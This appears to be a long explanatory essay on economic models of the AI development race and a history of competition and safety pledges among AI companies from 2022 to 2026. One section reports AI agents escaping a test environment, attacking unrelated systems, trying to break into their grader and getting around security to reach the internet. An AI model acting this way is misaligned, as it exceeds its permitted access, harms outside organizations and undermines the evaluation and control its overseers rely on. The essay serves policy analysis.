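In the 2013 model, a team can always hope to gain from winning. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines whether firms would race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

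In an invented example, safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a disaster costs every firm 200. With two firms and a 20 percent chance of disaster, AGI is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 to the winner. With four firms and a 40 percent chance, it is worth 60 − 80 = −20, so a firm with no rivals would not build it at that risk. But one of four equal firms expects 0.25 × 60 − 80 = −65 if it stays in the race. If it quits, and its exit lowers the chance of disaster only to 38 percent, it expects −0.38 × 200 = −76. So it stays, even though all four would be better off if nobody built AGI.

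Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a disaster hurts firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate". Bueno de Mesquita adds that this could explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A common rule would relieve the pressure on all of them.

The model also implies that limiting developers' computing power, a popular proposal, could backfire in an industry with only a few developers. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they also make it safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety.

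*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a huge potential disaster won't deter a race to AGI. If the developer that comes second also suffers from the winner's mistake, a disaster harms it equally whoever wins, so the prospect of disaster doesn't affect its decision whether to race.

That is true only if the rival would go ahead anyway and be just as dangerous. In the example with four firms, if one firm's exit lowered the chance of disaster to 32 percent instead of 38, the firm would expect −64 and would quit. Each developer therefore needs to know how much its own restraint reduces the total danger.

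The same disagreement appears in models of states. People who favor racing often describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing also makes an opponent more likely to race, and that given this and the other dangers, racing is not in a country's own interest. A model from RAND suggests that incentives will continue to favor faster development. But *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative existential risk to such a game could create conditions for cooperation.

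### How much danger stops a race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out how large the danger must be. In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed between a halt and full speed, and can change it at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed, whatever the firms do. While the leading AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can occur at some hazard rate. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

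If the hazard rate is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, two cutoffs determine the outcome:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race;
- above (1 − g)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is;
- between the cutoffs, either can happen.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when they both race instead of keeping pace with safety research. The upper cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing.

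Suppose safety research moves at half of full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent a year. The cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year. At 7 percent, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety, and each will do so if it trusts the other to, but both will race if each expects the other to race. An agreement could help even without penalties, because neither firm wants to break it as long as the other will respond by racing.

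A risk that counts as "low" in this model can be very high by ordinary standards. Both firms still race when the hazard rate is just under 5 percent a year, which means about a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. The firms count a disaster only as lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about harm to society would slow down more readily.

Restraint is harder when it starts late. A system already far ahead of safety research stays dangerous during a pause, so pausing does little to reduce the danger at first and sacrifices growth. If safety research is far enough behind, the leader prefers to keep racing.

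### Eighteen months or 69

Unlike Fudenberg and Koh, Gan (2026) attaches dates and probabilities to AI, in what he calls an illustrative calibration. In his *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs are developing AI through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety research gets 5 percent, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe can come from having a dangerous system in use (state risk) or from training a stronger one (transition risk). Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both risks. Slowing down therefore helps because people know more about safety when each new system arrives, but it also hurts because they live with each dangerous system for longer.

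| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs bear all the harm they add, but still compete for a prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

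The gap between the top row and the common rule comes from what each month of delay costs a lab. Under a common rule, labs lose only the interest on later profits, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month. They accept another month if it lowers the cumulative risk by at least 0.0025. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers the cumulative risk by

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly interest rate, κ is how strongly a month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to about 0.083, or 33 times as much.

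Part of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the harm its speed adds, which triples the figure from 0.0025 to 0.0075. The rest arises because the labs are competing for a prize, and a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab that waits while its rivals go ahead may therefore lose the prize.

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize for speed first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap with the common rule. If labs first have to bear all the harm they add, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The prize's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. Both orders are legitimate because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores most of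 the harm is much more willing to gamble for a prize.

### What the calibration assumes

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The three labs and the judgment about how much a period of strict safety checks would help come from the same example. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model can therefore show only what would explain such a pace, and can't predict how fast labs will race.

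If the chance of catastrophe in a race is assumed to be 25 percent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap. If the assumed chance is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed speed, because labs that ignored most of the harm would go faster even without a prize. The model also can't reproduce that speed if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that speeding up greatly reduces exposure, and no strength of contest makes the assumed 50 percent a stable choice.

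The most important unknown is how much safety research achieves. Gan (2026) acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that nobody has measured this. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

The companion paper also shows that the risk after a delay depends on how labs use the extra time. A one-year delay leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe if safety research keeps its 5 percent share. If a lab instead spends the first months entirely on safety and later puts all its spare computing power into it, the chance falls to 8 percent in one of Gan's scenarios, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

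The 69-month path is hard to take literally. Labs on that path spend almost nothing on capability research and finish only because computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold. Investors probably would not pay for that many chips while the labs barely used them to improve their products. The one-year delay is a more realistic guide to what a common rule could do, and its benefit is much smaller.

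### When one lab slows down

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, its rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This reduction is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs, because the other two are still building dangerous systems and a catastrophe at either one ruins everybody.

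Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since rivals in their model slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step toward caution by easing off if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and by speeding up if it is small. Neither result shows that unilateral restraint is useless. An 18-point drop in the chance of catastrophe would benefit the public enormously, but the lab providing it would lose ground in the race.

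Requiring more safety research has a similar weakness. If all three labs raise its share of their computing power from 5 to 25 percent, they race harder, putting the other 75 percent into capability research and leaving none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 54 percent, but the same safety effort under a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue.

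### Knowing more about rivals

In the 2013 model, information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh conclude that transparency makes restraint easier. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once, so they can respond to news of a close rival only by choosing a lower level. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep making choices, so a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up, which discourages the rival from speeding up.

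That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its best systems for a while. In the earlier example with cutoffs of 5 and 10 percent, suppose the firms discount future profits by 15 percent a year. If the hazard rate is 6 percent, joint restraint holds if new systems become visible within about two years. At 5.1 percent, where firms are barely better off cooperating, new systems have to become visible in less than three months.

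Gan examines a more radical kind of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, so working faster no longer helps a lab win. Each lab's research also advances all the labs equally, so each lab bears the full danger its work adds. Both reasons for racing disappear, and the labs slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it.

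Publication would work less well in practice. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to rush that part. Foreign rivals can read the findings too. The model also omits people who might use published methods to do harm. It probably supports only a narrower conclusion, that a lab has less reason to hurry when its lead won't last. Publishing safety findings, by contrast, helps rivals avoid accidents without showing them how to build stronger systems.

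### How many developers?

In most of these models, having fewer developers is better. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. He assumes each new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when more firms share a fixed amount of computing power.

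Polborn (2025), who later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a different result. In his model of dangerous technologies, the danger arises when a lone developer gains one rival, and further rivals make everyone less reckless. All the developers end up equally active, at a level that depends only on the most reckless of them. The effect of a fifth or sixth developer is therefore uncertain. The models' results are more consistent on the danger of going from one developer to two.

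### Racing in a laboratory

People may not behave like the firms in a model. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this by recruiting people online, pairing them as rival companies and having them choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and paid more right away. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

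A winner also risked a setback that would wipe out all its earnings from the race. The probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The stakes differed greatly between the groups. In a game of average length, two players who always chose safe would each expect 59 units. Two who always chose unsafe would each expect 61 units if the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 7 if it was 90 percent. Yet participants' behavior differed little:

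| Maximum risk | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that people's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people played.

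Participants in every group had a strong incentive to choose unsafe once, so doing so was not necessarily foolish. Against a rival who always chose safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the riskiest group it carried only a 10 percent chance of a setback.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In one of their simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then do so about 70 percent of the time. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

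The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the two fullest analyses, players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe when both players had just chosen safe, but this result was statistically significant in only one. After choosing unsafe themselves, players were more likely to do so again if they were ahead. Since unsafe choices also put players ahead, it is hard to separate cause from effect.

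In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models are mostly about harm that falls on everyone. Every participant had a rival, so the results can't show how much risk people would have taken alone. The study is good evidence that people playing for small sums copy a rival's risky behavior, but only tentative evidence about executives, who have advisers, investors and the law to consider.

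### Missing from the models

These models largely leave out benefits to users. In Gan's model, labs earn nothing from serving customers, and Fudenberg and Koh count only what firms earn. Neither model gives any value to a medicine arriving five years sooner, beyond the profit it brings. Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation. The models can therefore show that a race is more dangerous than a common rule, but not that it is worse overall.

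The models also treat safety mainly as a drag on a developer's speed, but it can attract customers. A bank or hospital may refuse to buy a system that leaks data or ignores instructions, and developers may then compete to be safer. This competition works best for failures that buyers can see before they buy. The passengers on the *Moselle* could not inspect its boilers, and customers are even less able to judge whether a future system will escape human control.

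A lone developer looks safe in these models because it has nobody to race. But no competitor could expose its mistakes or offer an alternative if it abused its power, and a government that depended on it would struggle to regulate it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) considers competition policy a critical tool against such dangers. If a model includes only accidents, its results will tend to favor mergers, even if the merged company could dominate everyone else.

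Finally, developers in most of these models know the odds of disaster and agree on them, but real developers disagree widely, and the one that thinks the danger is smallest has the least reason to wait. Developers can also misjudge each other, as American officials misjudged the Soviet Union when they built missiles to close a gap that didn't exist.

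## The race among AI developers, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and Google's managers soon declared a "code red". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. The following month Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, released a rival, Claude, and Elon Musk set up another competitor, xAI. These companies expected a large reward for being first. In an email that The New York Times reported in April 2023, a Microsoft executive told colleagues that the first company to introduce such a product wins in the long run "just because they got started first."

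Since then AI has become much cheaper and far more capable, and the leaders of most of these companies have said that it is advancing too fast.

### Prices, capabilities and proofs

Stanford University's AI Index (2025) found that a model about as good as the first ChatGPT cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Chips of a given performance got about 30 percent cheaper each year, which alone would have cut the price by only half. Most of the remaining drop probably came from smaller and better-designed models.

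Some of the fall in AI prices came from companies undercutting one another. Reuters reported that in May 2024, after the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free hours later. Costs don't fall that much in a day, so the cuts must have come out of the companies' profits or their investors' money. Rivalry clearly caused the cuts, but the low prices may not last if investors are subsidizing them.

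The effect of competition on the pace of technical progress is harder to determine. According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months, or slightly more than triples each year. But METR, the nonprofit that devised this measure, traced the trend back to 2019, when far fewer companies were competing. The race after ChatGPT can't have started the trend, though it probably helped to sustain it. Training runs became much more expensive, and investors paid for them because they hoped to own a stake in the winning company, so the investment was partly a result of competition.

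Money contributed to the recent growth in what models can do, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main cause. Rivalry gives a company a reason both to look for better algorithms and to hide them. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers."

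The mathematical results of November 2026 suggest how little any one company added. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Four days later OpenAI released AI solutions to two of the biggest open problems in optimization. The companies' general-purpose models were just as close. The research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, a score of 174 on its capabilities index. That was five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the recent rate. By November 17 Epoch had found that OpenAI's newest model roughly tied that score.

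If either company had not existed, the public would probably have waited a few months longer for similar abilities. Such a delay matters little for a conjecture that had been open for 167 years, but it could matter a great deal for a medicine. Without the prize all the companies were chasing, the public might have waited years.

Some of the new abilities make other technology safer. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Proving similar properties of one operating system kernel, seL4, had taken a publicly funded Australian laboratory about 20 person-years. The new proofs are a spillover from the race, because companies built the models mainly to sell them. But there is no sign that anyone was racing to verify the libraries, and a public laboratory with access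 to the same model could have done the work.

### Weaker tests and weaker promises

The same Microsoft email said that it would be a fatal error "to worry about things that can be fixed later." Bing's chatbot soon threatened some users and declared its love to others. In this case Microsoft was able to fix the problem later. Ten days after the launch, it limited conversations to five questions each, explaining that very long chats confused the model and that it could find such problems only by letting people use it.

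OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that some testers were getting only days with new models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, and some dangerous abilities take time to find. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's risks came to light only after two months.

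In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its safety framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Few companies have stated so explicitly in policy that competition could loosen their safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the decision, and to remain more careful than the rival.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment in its 2023 policy to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

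This explanation is coherent, and the formal models would predict it. But Anthropic gave up the promise in the circumstances it was meant for. A promise to pause matters most when a developer has rivals, because a developer without any can usually wait without losing much.

These cases are better evidence about motives than most of the historical ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both named their rivals as a reason for changing their rules, while historians can only guess whether a steamboat captain held in his steam because of a rival. But nobody has shown that the older rules would have prevented a particular accident.

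### Agents outside their test environments

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, escaped a test environment. They attacked outside systems unrelated to their task, including the software-sharing platform Hugging Face, and tried to break into the program grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Anthropic later reported four cases of its models getting into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed an incident, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

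*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety concerns that people inside the company had raised months before its models started breaking into other organizations' systems. This is what we would expect if the haste of a race were to blame, though managers without rivals ignore warnings too. Ignorance probably also contributed, as it did to boiler accidents, since few people had seen how large groups of capable agents behave.

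OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September, after another model got around security measures to reach the internet. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position.

### Calls for a slower race

In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause, but no leading company paused. Musk signed the letter about two weeks after incorporating xAI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now argues that pausing would have achieved little because models then could not deceive people or carry out long tasks, so safety researchers had little to study.

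By 2026 the companies were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. Anthropic published a report on it on June 4. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company planned to ask governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for setting a deliberate pace. The signers were asking for the option to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet.

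There was a lull in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a caution flag in a motor race, as Cook-Deegan had done with the gene-splicing pause. He pointed out that no formal agreement required AI companies to slow down, although the White House planned to vet models before release and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry body to test them.

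Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for more in September. He gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a more capable group of agents that behaved like OpenAI's might do catastrophic damage. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet. His plan had three steps:

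1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance unchecked, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

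Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that AI should slow down, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. AI stocks fell that week. Martin, who works on national security at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma.

### Audits without a limit

On September 29 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

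1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterward.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements and does not address speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also said that the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Amodei called the accord "a start." David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

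Steamboat inspectors under the 1838 law depended on the owners they inspected. Similarly, the AI companies choose and admit their own auditors and can redact parts of their reports. The accord is still better than no audits, because an outsider who has seen the evidence can at least report that something is missing, as METR did.

On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January at the earliest, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). It promised to wait longer if the work did not meet its safety standards by then, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using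 it in research to make later models more capable.

These are small steps. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total eight weeks and would delay only one use of the models. Amodei calls this an experiment on the way to a real speed limit.

OpenAI's essay of the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, accepted that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power." But it argued that superintelligence needs two rules. The first would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, with the limit rising over time. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each new level of capability. Stephen Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point, because a rising limit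 doesn't restrain developers until someone has decided what must happen before it rises.

### What to measure

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested an answer earlier in November. Before a model learns to chat or write code, it learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, the loss is the average of

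−ln p

over a large amount of text, and the perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8 and a loss of about 2.1. If a better model gives it one in four, the perplexity falls to 4 and the loss to about 1.4.

Pachocki published how loss had fallen in OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that each company promise not to go below a set limit on loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a stated milestone. It could then move to the next limit.

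On December 4 Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return, which was unusual between rivals. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Such a limit would not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company could stop at the permitted loss and still make its model much more capable. Rivals would also have to test their models on the same text for the numbers to be comparable.

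A limit on computing power would have a different gap, because advanced models could fall below it. Kaplan says that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that some of these models advanced the frontier. California's AI safety law of 2025 uses the same number to define a frontier model. If better algorithms let companies do more with less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss more and more of the models that matter.

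Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures relate more directly to what people fear, but collecting them depends heavily on access to the company's private records.

On December 8 Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported that the two companies were sharing data but still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, thinks loss is promising as one of several measures. He also discusses a proposal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to let companies use a model for their own AI research only after releasing it to the public. That would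 stop a company from building up a secret lead, but Mowshowitz fears it would also give a company that wanted to use a risky model internally a new reason to release it.

On December 7 members of California's legislature introduced two AI bills, AB 1 and SB 27. Mowshowitz endorses both, although he thinks they need work. Amodei wants a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit speed.

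### Would China slow down?

The American government's main objection to slowing down is that China would not. When The New York Times asked Vance in May 2025 whether the government could pause AI if it had to, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the White House still does not want to lose its advantage.

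The effect of a slowdown depends on the size of the American lead. Most estimates put the best Chinese models some months behind the best American ones. If the gap is six months and China continues at full speed, a six-week delay by every American company would use up about a quarter of it. But Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, which is longer than the lead. He says that pacing need not sacrifice the lead, partly because he would keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they might advance more slowly if the Americans did. Both arguments are plausible, but neither shows that the United States could safely wait two years by itself.

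Amodei is therefore counting on some agreement with Beijing. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side able to deter the other. But nobody has a way to count improvements to an algorithm as inspectors and satellites could count missile silos.

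China's government has been more willing to talk than Vance's answer suggests. It signed a declaration on AI risks with the United States, Britain and others in 2023, and in July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. Neither document limited how fast AI models could improve. The Chinese government also objects strongly to the chip restrictions that Amodei wants to keep. In September 2026 the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

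Nobody has seriously offered China an agreement to slow AI development, so the claim that it would never slow down is an untested prediction. The American government should not assume that China would accept, but it could find out without giving anything up by proposing a limit that takes effect only if each side can check that the other is complying.

The US government can also act quickly against an AI company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). If the government can do that, it could presumably enforce a limit on how fast US companies develop AI.

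### Who gains from a speed limit?

Many people distrust a call for restraint from the leading company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He thinks the industry should not set its own pace. The Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald (2026) asked in a headline whether the two American companies were slowing down only to avoid an emergency or also to profit from monopoly. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a more ordinary motive, that spending billions on ever larger models may not appeal to investors.

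A limit on AI capabilities could protect the leading companies. If every company has to stop at the same level, those already there keep their customers and save the cost of developing the next model, while newcomers face the same audits with less money to pay for them. Schumpeter would have been familiar with the argument that restraining competition benefits everyone.

The suspicion fits some of the facts poorly. Anthropic delayed its training run without waiting for its rivals to do the same, and AI companies' share prices initially fell in response to the September proposals. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted mandatory tests only for models above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most small developers. A company can sincerely fear its product and also see an advantage in rules that suit it. The sensible response is to judge the rules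 separately from the motive and to have somebody other than the leading companies write them.

American antitrust law makes it risky for rival AI developers to agree on limits. It forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, because customers then pay more or get less. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI company was by then called. According to the Associated Press, the suit treats their leaders' public support for slowing down as an illegal agreement. The companies can answer that making similar public statements is not an agreement. If they did sign one, safety might be a poor defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition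 is too dangerous, and that such arguments belong in Congress.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that companies didn't need to wait for one. Pachocki's proposal may have a legal advantage, since each company would adopt the limits individually. But companies would have little assurance that their rivals would keep the limits, since any of them could drop them on its own.

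Other critics doubt the danger. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, thinks the evidence shows that AI helps programmers, not that runaway self-improvement is near. If he is right, a slowdown would delay benefits to avoid an imaginary harm. The November proofs make it harder to believe that AI is only a handy assistant, but they do not show that it can improve itself without people.

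### Joining the race to improve it

Anthropic's founders believed that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it, and that a careful company at the front could change how the others behaved. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Good practices also attract good employees, and rivals then copy those practices to compete for the same people. Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice.

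He admits that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also pushes the whole field forward.

Some good practices spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its precautions to its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. By mid-November it had signed agreements with four organizations. Anthropic also supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Legislators may take a safety rule more seriously when a company that would have to obey it says it is workable.

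All of these practices required fairly little sacrifice. The evidence is much weaker for practices that make a company fall behind in the race. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition, but OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. Anthropic's promise to pause did not lead its rivals to make equally firm ones, and Anthropic eventually withdrew it. OpenAI stopped training in September 2026 because of its model's behavior, two months before Anthropic announced a delay. OpenAI was also the first to publish its loss figures, so the influence runs in both directions.

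The history of the industry also counts against the argument. DeepMind's founders were already worried about dangerous AI when they started the company in 2010. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 largely because they did not trust Google, which had bought DeepMind, to be the first to build advanced AI. People who thought OpenAI was not careful enough then left to found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Each group had reasons to think it would be more responsible than the last, but its company became another competitor.

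An extra competitor may do a lot of harm. In Gan's calibration, a third racing lab would have to reduce the danger by more than a quarter to offset the danger added by its entry. But if Anthropic had never existed, many of its researchers and much of its investors' money would probably have gone to its rivals, and the race might have been nearly as fast, with fewer people in it arguing for caution.

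In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organized a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The signers objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited a promise that Anthropic dropped in February. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signers want AI to slow down, while others want it to speed up.

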